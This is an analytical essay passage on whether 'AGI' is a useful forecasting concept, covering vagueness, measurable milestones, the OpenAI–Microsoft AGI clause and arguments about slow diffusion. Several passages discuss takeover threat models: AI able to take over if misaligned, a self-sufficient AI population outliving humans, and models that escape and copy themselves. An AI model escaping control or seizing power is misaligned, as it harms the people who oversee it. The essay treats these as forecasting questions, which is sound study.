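Of the explanations for why vague language is useful, the one that fits AGI best is that people can't foresee every situation in which their words will apply. Lipman lists this as a possible direction for research, though he says nobody has a plausible model of it yet. People write contracts that require "appropriate care", for example, because an exact rule would bind them in circumstances they never imagined. AI researchers have met such circumstances repeatedly. Ord recalls that they used to call a problem "AI-complete" if a machine that could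 solve it would be able to do everything else, and that chess once looked like such a problem. If everyone had agreed in 1980 to define AGI as a machine that could beat the world chess champion, AGI would have arrived in 1997, in a computer that couldn't hold a conversation. People who had kept the vaguer term could decide that chess was not what they had meant, though the same freedom allows people to redefine the term whenever a prediction proves embarrassing.

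Other replies to Lipman concern what a listener can do with a vague word. The computer scientist Kees van Deemter argues in *Vagueness Facilitates Search* that vagueness helps people find things. Suppose the speaker would call anyone over 1.80 metres tall, the driver draws the line at 1.85, and Mr X is 1.82. A driver who treats "tall" as an exact category will check everyone above 1.85 and then not know where to look next. One who treats it as a matter of degree will work down from the tallest person and soon reach Mr X. This helps when people draw the line in different places, as they do with AGI. But Lipman's driver also starts with the tallest person while using a precise word, so the benefit seems to come more from ranking people by height than from the vagueness of "tall".

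Égré and Spector (2024), in *Explaining vague language*, discuss a result that vague words can be strictly more informative than precise ones. An organiser who expects about 40 guests, and would be a little surprised by 30 or 50, conveys more by saying "about 40" than "between 30 and 50", because the vague phrase suggests that the middle is likelier than the ends. Lipman answers that the organiser could do at least as well by stating the probabilities, so the vague phrase has an advantage only if stating them is harder, as it is for most people. AI forecasters already publish whole probability distributions, so they have less reason to be vague about dates.

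Vagueness might also be a by-product that serves no purpose. Franke suggests in *Lipman's Puzzle Revisited* that it arises in a population whose members learned a word in different ways and perceive things differently. Each speaker might then have a fairly definite idea of AGI, and the word would be vague only in the group's usage.

Lipman's theorem is compatible with the argument from agreement among sharpenings. He proves that vague language cannot do better than the best precise language. It can still do equally well, as it does when every sharpening leads to the same decision. His players also need no effort to establish a precise language. Real planners would have to negotiate a definition of AGI, persuade others to adopt it and hope that it didn't turn out like the chess test. That effort isn't worthwhile when the decision would be the same anyway.

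### Does the word get less useful as AI gets closer?

Ord told 80,000 Hours in July 2026 that AGI was no longer quite the right thing to forecast. A forecast of when AGI will arrive is little help in planning if the answer might be "last year". Ord forecasts transformative AI instead. Wiblin said he had also switched, from forecasting AGI to forecasting recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems.

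Toner concludes that people should drop the term "AGI". She thinks it was useful while AI was far from meeting any definition of it, but stopped being useful as early as 2022. She expects that in ten years, talk of when people will build AGI will sound outdated. She allows that vagueness is sometimes welcome, as in the slang term "AGI-pilled", which describes someone who thinks AI will soon be a very big deal.

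Toner and Ord agree that the concept once worked, that it worked because AI was far away, and that forecasters now need another target. They disagree about how much of the concept to keep. Ord still calls AGI a sensible concept and has an opinion about whether current models qualify, whereas Toner thinks the word now misleads people who use it with different meanings. Her complaint is mainly about ambiguity, which the argument from agreement also covers. In the early 2000s, every definition of AGI described something far beyond a spam filter, so anyone who thought such machines would need safety research had the same reason to start it under any of those definitions. Today some definitions fit models already on sale and others don't, so they call for very different preparations.

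People who are close can check directly what they need to know, an advantage that neither of them dwells on. A hiker standing in the haze can look at the path and see whether it is time to rope up, without deciding whether the haze is a cloud. A company wondering whether to give its data analysis to an AI system can try the system on last year's data. For decisions like these, the word stops guiding people just when they can get better guidance by looking. Losing that guidance matters more for work that has to begin years before anyone can look, such as negotiating a treaty.

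Ord claims that the concept of AGI gets less useful close up, but an event can also be too far away for the concept to be useful. Ord writes that before ChatGPT, having long timelines meant seeing no sign that AGI would arrive within 30 years and thinking it premature to work on controlling it. For people with that view, "AGI" had clear cases but didn't affect what they did. A vague concept is most useful when the event is close enough to affect a plan that starts now, but not so close that the plan's success depends on where the concept's boundary is.

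### Does a more distant word only postpone the problem?

Toner suggests "superintelligence" for people who want a single word for AI far beyond today's, though she admits that it is a fuzzy cloud too. Ord's "transformative AI" also has vague conditions. If AI keeps improving, both terms will eventually be as awkward as "AGI" is now.

Postponing the problem can still be worthwhile, because a planner needs the word only until the plan is made. If talking about clouds led hikers to pack a rope, they have already benefited from the word by the time they reach the haze.

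It is unclear how long the postponement will last. Toner notes that superintelligence is conceptually far from current AI, but that nobody knows how many years away it is. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo puts the chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at more than 50 per cent, and Erdil puts it at about 20 per cent. Toner's replacement would be useful for little more than a year after she proposed it if Kokotajlo is right, but could be useful for a decade or more if Erdil is. Progress as fast as Kokotajlo expects would also move AI through the borderline zone quickly, leaving less time to argue about the word but also less time to prepare.

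A term for a later stage of AI is a poor substitute for "AGI" when the important change comes earlier. Suppose a trade union is planning retraining for office workers and expects most job losses at around human-level AI. If it replaces "AGI" with "superintelligence" in its plans because the newer word is less contested, it will prepare too late. For predictions of this kind, Toner recommends naming the development that would cause the change. The union could forecast when AI will be as adaptable as people, which she links to massive job losses. Someone worried that AI might dispense with humanity could forecast when AI will no longer need people to supply its energy and chips.

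## Replacing AGI with measurable milestones

A union that forecasts when AI will be as adaptable as people is forecasting the change it cares about, but it has no agreed way to tell when that change has happened. An *operational definition* would help because it defines a term by a test or measurement whose result people can check. "An AI model has passed the bar exam" is operational, unlike "AI is as good as a lawyer."

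Ord had to defend his thresholds for transformative AI when a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum objected, in the comments under the Forethought essay, that they were hardly clearer than "AGI".

### The case against Ord's thresholds

The reader thought that Ord's three examples (AI able to take over, half of all people permanently unemployable, and technological progress at double the rate) were very different from one another and that each was vague. Nobody knows how to test whether AI could take over, so people would probably argue about it for years, as they have about AGI. It is also unclear how "permanently unemployable" differs from unemployed. The reader concluded that the vagueness "compounds", and that Ord needed other milestones if he wanted to ground the debate in something measurable, because these would become less useful as AI approached them.

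The complaint about unemployability is sound. When Forethought's essay appeared on the forum LessWrong, readers tried and failed to define the phrase. One asked which people the 50 per cent referred to, since the global labour force is only about 45 per cent of the world's population and a quarter of it worked in farming in 2019. The same reader asked whether a laid-off office worker would count if they could return to their parents' village and get a job in a shop. Another suggested counting people who are of so little use to employers that they stay unemployed until they leave the labour force. Someone replied that people mostly leave the labour force by growing old, so an ageing population might eventually meet that definition even without AI.

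The reader is probably right about takeover too, although most of the argument about it would come from ignorance. Any experiment to find out whether AI could take over would risk a takeover. Vagueness adds some doubt, because it is unclear how much control would count as having "taken over".

But vagueness doesn't compound in the way the reader suggests. As long as conditions stay met once AI has met them, requiring any one of them, or all of them, never produces a longer doubtful period than the longest of the separate ones. Suppose it is doubtful from 2030 to 2034 whether AI has doubled the rate of progress, from 2031 to 2033 whether it has made half of all people unemployable, and from 2036 to 2040 whether it could take over. If any one of these is enough to make AI transformative, the doubt lasts from 2030 to 2033, when AI has clearly made half of all people unemployable. That is a year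 less than the doubt about progress alone. If all three are necessary, the doubt lasts from 2036 to 2040, as long as it does for takeover.

The range from 2030 to 2040 is a result of ambiguity, since it exists only for someone who doesn't know whether Ord means "any" or "all". People disagree about how wide the range would really be. One LessWrong reader at first expected AI to become able to take over years after it met the other two conditions. Another replied that by then a huge number of AI systems would be doing conceptual work on AI algorithms more than 100 times as fast as people do today, and thought that ten years of human research and a month of retraining would be enough to get from top-human-level AI to wildly superhuman AI. At 100 times the speed, ten years of research would take about five weeks, so the thresholds could hardly be years apart.

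The first reader then weakened the claim, calling the gap "plausible". AI might be able to do most paid work with little supervision but still lack something that original research requires, and this might last a few years. So the disagreement is about whether AI can replace half the workforce without also being an excellent researcher. If it can't, a planner can use any of Ord's thresholds and get nearly the same date.

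### Ord's reply

Ord agreed that his examples were vague and could happen at different times. But he knew of no precise, verifiable definition that would help as much in estimating when people need to have solved alignment or paused AI development. One test he had cited in the essay was the year in which AI could replace 99 per cent of current fully remote jobs. He pointed out that anyone who uses that test must also forecast how its date relates to the deadline for alignment.

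This is true, but Ord needs the further forecast as well. To estimate when AI could take over, a forecaster needs some view of what AI will be able to do each year and which abilities a takeover would require. A verifiable test lets the forecaster make these two judgements separately. Suppose two people both put the alignment deadline in 2036, but one expects AI to pass the remote-work test in 2033 and the other expects it to pass in 2038, so they agree on the deadline by accident. If AI passes the test in 2033, the second person will learn of a mistake they would have missed by forecasting only the deadline.

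Even so, a precise test is little help to a planner if passing it is only weakly linked to the deadline. If the deadline could fall anywhere from three years before AI passes the test to three years after, someone choosing a five-year project gains little from knowing exactly when AI will pass.

Ord also objected that forecasters focus too much on the last 1 per cent of jobs. People may let only humans do some jobs, for reasons of legal responsibility or personal relationships, and these jobs have no bearing on whether AI is dangerous. Suppose that AI could replace 98 per cent of remote jobs by 2034, and that the law reserves the remaining 2 per cent for humans until 2050. If "able to replace" includes being legally allowed to, AI passes a 98 per cent test in 2034 but does not pass a 99 per cent test until 2050.

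That is a good objection to a threshold of 99 per cent, but not to verifiable tests in general. A threshold of 90 per cent would be just as easy to check, and a small group of protected jobs could not delay the date it is met.

The reader's argument assumed that Ord wanted something measurable and uncontroversial. He didn't, so the argument shows that his forecast will be hard to score, but not that he chose the wrong threshold for planning. If somebody asks in 2040 whether a median of 2038 was a good estimate, the answer may depend on what counts as unemployable.

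### What people have proposed instead

Forecasters have used operational definitions for years. Forethought's essay charts forecasts from Metaculus, a site that collects people's predictions and later scores them. Over five years, the average forecast of the time left until AGI fell from about 50 years to about 5. To make such forecasts scorable, Metaculus had to replace "AGI" with a list of feats.

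Its question about "weakly general" AI requires one system to do four things. The system must pass a Turing test of the type required for the silver Loebner Prize, which is awarded in a chatbot contest. It must score 90 per cent on Winograd schemas, which are sentences with pronouns that take common sense to interpret, and match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam. It must also learn to explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* in under 100 hours of play. A harder question about "general" AI requires, among other things, assembling a detailed model of a Ferrari from instructions.

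These conditions are far more exact than "human-level", but some of them are now outdated. The Loebner Prize was last held in 2019. The SAT condition allows fewer than ten SAT exams in the system's training data, which was a sensible way to prevent memorisation when the question was written. Developers now train models on much of the web, so a model that could ace any SAT paper might still fail this condition. The feats are also very different from anything people need to prepare for. A system without robotic hands could automate AI research but be unable to build the Ferrari, and a company could train a system on the four easier feats without making it good at much else.

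Another approach is to give AI a score. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI that matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They take ten broad abilities from research on human intelligence, test each one, and count each for a tenth of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 scored 57 per cent. People can check the scores but still dispute the weights. A system with full marks for nine abilities and none for storing new memories would score 90 per cent, although it could never learn a colleague's name. If the ten scores were multiplied instead of added, the same system would get zero.

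The AI Futures Project defines several milestones by comparing AI with workers. Its Automated Coder is an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. This milestone suits the group's purpose of modelling how fast AI speeds up AI research, but no company is likely to face that choice, so outsiders have to guess what it would prefer. The group defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds the best humans by twice as much as they exceed the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. In chess, if the median professional had a rating of 2,500 and the champion 2,850, the AI would need 3,550. Most tasks, such as negotiating or researching history, have no such ratings, so nobody could calculate the level an AI would need.

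Forecasts can still be wide when the milestone is carefully defined. A reader commenting on Ord's essay pointed out that Kokotajlo's 80 per cent interval for superintelligence ran from 2027 to 2195, and that Eli Lifland's ran from 2028 to 2165. Lifland is another member of the group.

Ajeya Cotra chose her milestone for its connection to one danger. In Planned Obsolescence, the newsletter she edits, she proposes forecasting a "completely self-sufficient AI population". This means AI systems, together with their chips, power stations and robots, that could keep copying themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. They would have to repair their own buildings, mine quartz, turn it into wafers and chips, and find new materials when the old ones ran out. In January 2026, Cotra thought such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not would within ten.

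She is interested in whether AI could take over the world, and a misaligned AI that killed everybody before becoming self-sufficient would not survive either. She considered forecasting the ability to take over instead, but found that more confusing because it is unclear what counts as a takeover. Her milestone also reveals disagreements that the word "AGI" hides. She suspects that many people who think AGI is already here would find her ten-year forecast crazy.

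The milestone is more concrete than AGI, as Cotra says, but it is hard to check because the decisive test would require everyone to die. She expects an ambiguous period in which robots are everywhere, AI does most of the research, and nobody is sure how irreplaceable the last few human workers are. The milestone could also come too late for Ord's purpose. Cotra grants that AI might take over and keep control while still depending on people for physical work, so the deadline for alignment could pass before AI was self-sufficient.

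Toner recommends Cotra's milestone along with several others, each tied to a change it might trigger. Fully automated AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion, and conscious AI ought to change how people treat it. The word "fully" raises the same difficulty as Ord's last 1 per cent, because research might not count as fully automated if a single human still approves the budget. There is also no accepted test for consciousness.

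Toner also suggests some milestones that nobody could miss, such as civilisation's energy output growing tenfold every year. The world now uses about 20 terawatts. Four years of tenfold growth would bring that to 200,000 terawatts, more than all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Borderline cases would hardly matter at that speed, but anyone who waited for this milestone before preparing would start far too late.

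Toner prefers energy to economic statistics because some of the people who have thought most about the subject believe that the statistics might not reflect huge transformations. METR's *AGI*, a guide to definitions, lists a test that it attributes to Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, under which AGI means that the world economy is growing by 10 per cent a year. This test is among the easiest to apply because statisticians publish growth figures for every country, but if Toner's sources are right, AI could pass every other milestone here and still fail it.

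### How much the wording can move a date

The best evidence on wording comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has repeatedly surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. It randomly assigned them to different versions of the question. Some had to say when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. Others had to say when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. Both groups were to assume that science continued without major disruption. Their median forecasts were:

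| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

The 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents, so chance differences between the two groups can't explain a gap of 69 years.

The forecasts are also in the wrong order. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task could do every occupation too. Researchers should therefore have dated the automation of every occupation no later than that of every task, but they put it decades later. One possible reason is that, before the main question, the people asked about occupations had to estimate dates for particular jobs, such as surgeon, and name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. This gave them a hard case to think about, whereas "every task" may have brought to mind tasks that computers were already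 learning. Both questions had fairly exact definitions, but people still didn't reason from them consistently.

These surveys are now out of date as forecasts because AI has changed a great deal since 2023, but the wording of survey questions still matters. A new survey might ask experts when AI will beat nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happens this century.

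Two parts of that wording push the dates in opposite directions. "Every" delays the milestone until AI meets the standard in the last occupation. Priests and politicians do mainly non-physical work, and it isn't clear what it would mean for AI to outperform nine priests out of ten. METR avoids this by defining AGI as AI that automates "the vast majority" of non-physical work at an expert level. The assumption that the milestone is reached this century makes the dates earlier, because it excludes all the futures in which it takes longer. An expert who gave a median of 2050 under that assumption, but thought there was a 30 per cent chance of not reaching the milestone by 2100, would see only a 35 per cent chance of reaching it by 2050.

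### OpenAI, Microsoft and the AGI clause

Forecasters can tolerate some doubt about whether a milestone has arrived, but OpenAI and Microsoft found that companies can't when their contract depends on it.

Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, and OpenAI announced that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. The deal excluded AGI. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, Willison (2026) followed this condition through the companies' later announcements. Willison thought the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, which depends on what counts as "most economically valuable work", was not concrete enough for a contract.

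OpenAI's early solution was to specify who would decide. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI's six member board will decide when we've attained AGI*, the six directors of its non-profit would determine when it had attained AGI, and Microsoft's licences would not cover the resulting system. This guaranteed an answer without making the concept more precise, but it gave the decision to one of the interested parties. According to Fortune (2025), people saw the power to declare AGI as possible leverage for OpenAI, and Microsoft reportedly worried about a premature declaration.

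The contract later tied AGI to a profit figure. The Information reported in December 2024, in a passage that Willison quotes, that under an undisclosed 2023 agreement OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems were able to generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors could claim, about $100 billion. The figure came from OpenAI's cap on investors' returns, not from a theory of intelligence. OpenAI introduced the cap when it set up its for-profit arm, limiting first-round investors to 100 times their investment.

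The profit test is a very poor definition of AGI. Microsoft made a profit of about $100 billion in its 2025 financial year by selling ordinary software and cloud computing, and a company that gave AGI away would earn nothing from it. The test is also inexact, because auditors can add up the profits a system has made but not the profits it has "the ability" to make. It makes more sense as a contract term, because Microsoft needed to know that OpenAI couldn't cut it off before the investors had a chance to get their money back. A profit test provides that protection whether or not it measures intelligence.

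OpenAI (2025) published new terms on 28 October 2025, when Microsoft took a stake of roughly 27 per cent in the restructured company. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. Six months later, on 27 April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced terms in which the word "AGI" doesn't appear. The main changes were:

| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
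| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models made after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Microsoft's exclusive rights | Until AGI | None |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI, or through 2030 if that is sooner | Not in the announcement |
| OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |

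The panel took the decision away from OpenAI, but the definition of AGI remained vague. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* reports that the companies didn't disclose who would sit on the panel or what criteria it would use, and that Altman and Nadella made clear in a joint podcast that they had no shared definition. Altman was also relaxed about defining OpenAI's next goal, a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. He and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said they would "define what that means" when the time came, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless then make it the linchpin*.

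Well-informed panellists could have split evenly over a borderline system, and a great deal of money would have depended on the casting vote. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* puts OpenAI's payments at 20 per cent of its revenue. If revenue were $50 billion a year, each year of delay by the panel would have cost OpenAI another $10 billion. Because the question had no settled answer, the losing side would have had a strong reason to sue.

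In a joint statement with OpenAI on 27 February 2026, Microsoft still described the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it as unchanged. The April announcement then made the payments "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took this phrase to mean that the AGI clause was dead. His reading is right about the payments even if neither company explicitly repealed the clause, because they now end on a set date regardless of any decision by the panel. OpenAI's stated reasons for the change included certainty and greater predictability.

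The April terms avoid the vagueness of "AGI" by ending Microsoft's licence on a fixed date, but that date doesn't depend on what AI can do. The 2019 condition kept AGI out of a commercial licence, whereas the new terms no longer separate AGI from less capable AI. If OpenAI turned a superintelligent system into a product in 2029, Microsoft would have a licence to it until the end of 2032. If AI were still well short of human level in 2033, Microsoft's licence would have expired anyway, although it could have continued under the original condition.

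### When an exact test is worth having

OpenAI and Microsoft needed a precise threshold because they stood to gain from different answers and both had to accept the result. An author deciding whether to begin a book has no opposing party, and can leave the threshold vague unless the decision is close. Forecasters are somewhere in between, because nobody has to enforce a forecast but readers may later want to know whether it was right.

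Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027 without giving a test for whether the prediction had come true. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to supply an operational definition to make the prediction testable, and put its chance of coming true on that definition at about 6 per cent. A critic's definition is a weak way to hold a forecaster to account, because the forecaster can reply that they meant something else. The article gave Anthropic some credit for predicting anything, but said it would have been better if Anthropic had also predicted some intermediate steps.

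A precise date can make a forecast look more wrong than it was. A commenter on Ord's essay feared that once 2027 had passed, people would dismiss the scenario *AI 2027* and its warnings along with the date. One of the scenario's authors explained that 2027 had been Kokotajlo's median estimate when they began writing. He later moved it to 2028, but the draft was nearly finished and would have taken a lot of work to rewrite.

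People may also tailor their efforts to a test, particularly when money is at stake. If $10 billion a year had depended on a list of feats like Metaculus's, OpenAI would have had a strong incentive to train a system for exactly those feats, and Microsoft to look for technicalities such as the tenth SAT paper.

Forecasters can keep a vague but important threshold and use a measurable milestone to update their forecasts of it. Ord could continue to plan around transformative AI and add a statement such as, with invented numbers, "If AI can replace 90 per cent of today's remote jobs before 2032, I will move my median from 2038 to 2034." Others could then check whether AI had passed the test and whether he had moved his median as promised. They could also debate with him now whether four years is the right shift.

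## The argument that AGI is not a milestone at all

All these proposals, vague or measurable, assume that it is worth knowing when AI will reach some level of ability. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor deny this in *AGI is not a milestone*, a May 2025 essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They argue that no threshold of capability will bring sudden effects. They think businesses and policymakers would have no reason to act differently if a company announced that it had built AGI, on whatever definition.

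This argument is a harder challenge for Ord than the complaint that nobody can define AGI, because a better definition wouldn't answer it. Suppose everyone agreed that AI becomes AGI when it passes 90 of 100 tests, and a model passed its ninetieth on a Tuesday. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept the date and still say that nothing important would be different on Wednesday. They agree that people define AGI in too many ways, but call this "a symptom, not the disease". People care about AGI because of the effects they expect it to have, but they have to define it by the properties of an AI system, which don't determine those effects.

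### Three claims that people run together

"AGI is not a milestone" could mean any of these:

- There is no sharp boundary between AI that is AGI and AI that isn't.
- Nothing sudden happens when AI becomes AGI.
- AGI makes no important difference to the world.

None of them implies another, as some more familiar cases show:

| | Sharp boundary? | Sudden effect? | Important difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
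| The first nuclear explosion | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The first working transistor | Yes | No | Yes |
| A run on a bank | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hikers climbing into a cloud | No | No | Yes |
| A car reaching 100,000 miles | Yes | No | No |

Nobody can say how many worried customers make a bank run, but a run can close a bank within a day. The transistor was invented in December 1947 but took decades to change most people's lives.

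Narayanan and Kapoor argue for the claim about suddenness, but they don't think advanced AI is unimportant. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies too, and say the label is not meant to understate AI's impact. The philosopher Dan Williams makes a similar distinction in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026). He points out that people who expect superintelligence soon are combining a view about where AI is heading with a view about how fast and how far it will go.

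On these three questions, Ord and his critics could group AI with the hikers. They disagree about how closely the important changes will follow laboratory advances and whether forecasting those advances is useful.

### The nuclear comparison

The AI as Normal Technology essay takes its idea of a milestone from the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The project's success was observable, because anyone who saw the first test in July 1945 could tell that it had worked. It also had an immediate impact, because the bomb helped end World War II within weeks. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that AGI will not be observable and will not have an immediate impact.

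A milestone doesn't need either property, though. In December 1942 physicists in Chicago started the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction. They needed instruments to tell it was running, and the public didn't know about it. It was still a milestone for anyone planning the rest of the project, because it showed that reactors could work. The cloud has neither property, but the hikers were right to pack the rope. A planner needs a change to be large and to some extent foreseeable, and a gradual change can be both.

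Narayanan and Kapoor's arguments against certain policies depend more on how fast AI's effects spread. They reject a government "Manhattan Project for AGI", partly because nobody could tell when it had succeeded. They also see little point in American export controls on AI hardware, which they think would widen the lead over China by a few months at most. That is a trivial advantage if the benefits of AI take decades to arrive, but it could be a large one if they arrive within a year.

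### Waiting for diffusion

*Diffusion* is the spread of a technology through an economy. Electricity, computing and the internet each took decades to spread after the technical advances behind them, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same of AI. Companies have to build useful products, train their staff and reorganise their work, and governments have to change laws. Even the Industrial Revolution brought average growth of less than 3 per cent a year, and it transformed the world because that growth continued for so long.

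Ord's threshold already allows for much of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, because he defines it by AI's consequences. AI cannot double the rate of technological progress or make half of all people unemployable until people have put it to use, so slow diffusion would delay both. Someone persuaded by Narayanan and Kapoor might move Ord's median from 2038 to 2060, but would still be forecasting when AI crosses the same threshold.

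His remaining example, AI that could take over if it were misaligned, need not depend on companies reorganising. Cotra and Narayanan disagreed about this kind of risk in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation published in April 2025. Cotra granted that replacing the last human worker would have to wait for the most cautious employers in fields such as medicine and law. But she was worried about the first explosive consequence, and people who use AI to do harm don't wait for regulators.

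She asked what Narayanan would do if a trial found that AI could talk random high-school students through making smallpox. He hoped that earlier testing would give some warning, and preferred to control the materials. But he said some kind of pause in AI development could be warranted if the evidence was compelling and a pause would keep the ability away from attackers. So even Narayanan would act on some capability thresholds, although this one is much narrower than AGI.

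### What happened when AI learned to write code

Programming is a good test of the diffusion argument because AI is unusually good at writing code and programmers adopted AI tools quickly. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share their work. They compared developers who had adopted an AI tool with similarly active developers from exactly a year earlier, because apparent non-users in the same year might have been using AI privately.

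The study covers three generations of tools. Autocomplete suggests code as a person types, interactive agents write code alongside the person, and autonomous agents work alone on an assigned task. Between 21 and 30 weeks after adoption, the estimated increases were:

| | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 36% | 109% | 34% |
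| Pull requests (changes sent for review) | 11% | 65% | 72% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | No estimate |

The study's headline figures, a 180 per cent increase in commits and a 30 per cent increase in releases, come from adding up the separate effects, so no single group of developers went through the whole change. The autocomplete figures are for people who adopted it in 2022, and the agent figures are for people who adopted agents in 2025. Autonomous agents contribute to the 180 per cent but not the 30 per cent, because they can't release software themselves.

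Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the stage before with human effort. If AI multiplies the earlier stage's output by A, it multiplies the next stage's output by

G = [θ·A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ is the percentage by which the next stage's output rises when the earlier stage's output rises by 1 per cent. The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, measures how easily extra output from the earlier stage can make up for a shortage of human effort. The values that best fit the autocomplete results are θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, which give ρ = −3. With these values, doubling the earlier stage's output raises the next stage's by 43 per cent, and even unlimited output from the earlier stage raises it by only 59 per cent.

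There are five such steps between a line of code and a release, counting one for files that the table leaves out. Applying the formula five times shows that unlimited code would raise releases by about 9 per cent. Autocomplete, which helps only with writing code, raised them by 10 per cent, so on this model it had already produced roughly all the gain possible from writing code faster. Interactive agents did better because they also help with later stages.

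Developers released more software, but people did not use more of it. New iPhone and iPad apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026, but the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months did not rise. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79 to 86 per cent. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet.

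This is good evidence that a huge improvement in one ability can have a modest effect on what reaches the public. It also shows that slow adoption isn't the only cause of delay, since these developers had already adopted the tools. Demirer told MIT Sloan that the results reflect ways of working designed before AI (Eastwood, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*). That fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that companies have to reorganise before they get the full benefit.

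But the study can't show what later or more capable AI will do. Its data on developers end in March 2026, and it covers public projects, which leaves out most software companies write for themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor note that this omission matters because consumer apps compete for a fairly fixed amount of attention, whereas companies can always automate more of their work. The study also has no direct measure of quality.

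A more basic limit is that these tools still left much of the work to people. Suppose a job has ten steps that each take a person an hour. If AI does five of them instantly, the person can finish twice as many jobs. If it does nine, the person can finish ten times as many, and if it does all ten, human time no longer limits output. The steps left to people hold back the gains early on, so the largest gains come from automating the last few. Even if output has risen slowly so far, it could still rise rapidly once AI can do those last steps, which is roughly what many people mean by AGI.

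Narayanan and Kapoor answer this in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, published in AI as Normal Technology in June 2026. They divide software engineering into deciding what to build, building it, and delivering something that a person will answer for. They think AI has already compressed most of the building, and that better AI alone won't remove the other two parts. Customers and courts want a human to be accountable, and society can insist on one. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the tenth step stays human by choice. If people hand it over because AI does it better and more cheaply, the slow pattern could end abruptly. Data from 2025 can't show which will happen.

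Narayanan (2026) adds, in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote to a machine-learning conference, that ability is only part of what a job requires. An AI agent with 70 per cent accuracy might succeed every time on 70 per cent of tasks, or it might fail unpredictably three times in ten on any task. A company can safely automate work with the first agent by giving it only the tasks it can do, but it can't do this with the second. Narayanan's team found that over about two years of model releases, accuracy rose sharply but reliability rose by only five to ten percentage points. This is a reason to doubt that an AI system that passes a capability test is ready for work, though a forecaster could include reliability in the threshold.

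The evidence on jobs is mixed. Since March 2025 New York has asked companies that announce mass layoffs whether automation was a cause. By late May 2026 only one, Nespresso, had said yes, and it accounted for 46 of the roughly 25,000 workers affected. Companies might have reasons not to report automation as a cause. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a study by Federal Reserve economists, who found that employment of software engineers was still growing, but about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI.

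Another of their figures counts against the idea that AGI would give nobody a reason to act. In a survey of more than 1,000 executives, 21 per cent had made large job cuts in anticipation of AI, compared with 2 per cent who had made them because of AI already in use. Narayanan and Kapoor think the executives believed a misleading story, but people still lost their jobs before the technology had diffused. An announcement that a company had built AGI could have similar effects within weeks, and until April 2026 it could also have changed what OpenAI owed Microsoft.

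### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor base their view of AI's dangers on a distinction between capability and power. *Capability* is the capacity to solve specified tasks correctly, and *power* is the ability to change one's surroundings. Amodei's definition of "powerful AI" includes both capabilities, such as proving unsolved theorems, and powers that people have to grant an AI, such as ordering materials and directing experiments. Since people can withhold power from a system however capable it is, Narayanan and Kapoor see no critical point at which humanity can no longer stay in control.

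The distinction is useful, and it shows that Ord's threshold also mixes an AI's abilities with the conditions around it. Whether an AI could take over the world depends partly on how well people have secured their computers and laboratories, so the same model might meet the condition in one world and not in another.

It is less clear that people will withhold power. Cotra described a future in which human chief executives keep their titles but let AI make every decision, because their competitors do. Narayanan replied that the world was "definitely headed" that way, although he expected the change to take decades and wasn't sure it was a safety risk. In his 2026 keynote, he called a world where AI owns and runs companies "already dystopian", even if the AI is aligned. He thinks laws and politics can prevent it, but only with a lot of hard work.

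An AI can also gain power that people don't give it. Narayanan told Cotra that safety measures should assume every model can escape and copy itself. A model that escaped would have used its capabilities to gain some power without permission. He proposes building up defences against weaker models first, which works best if capabilities grow gradually.

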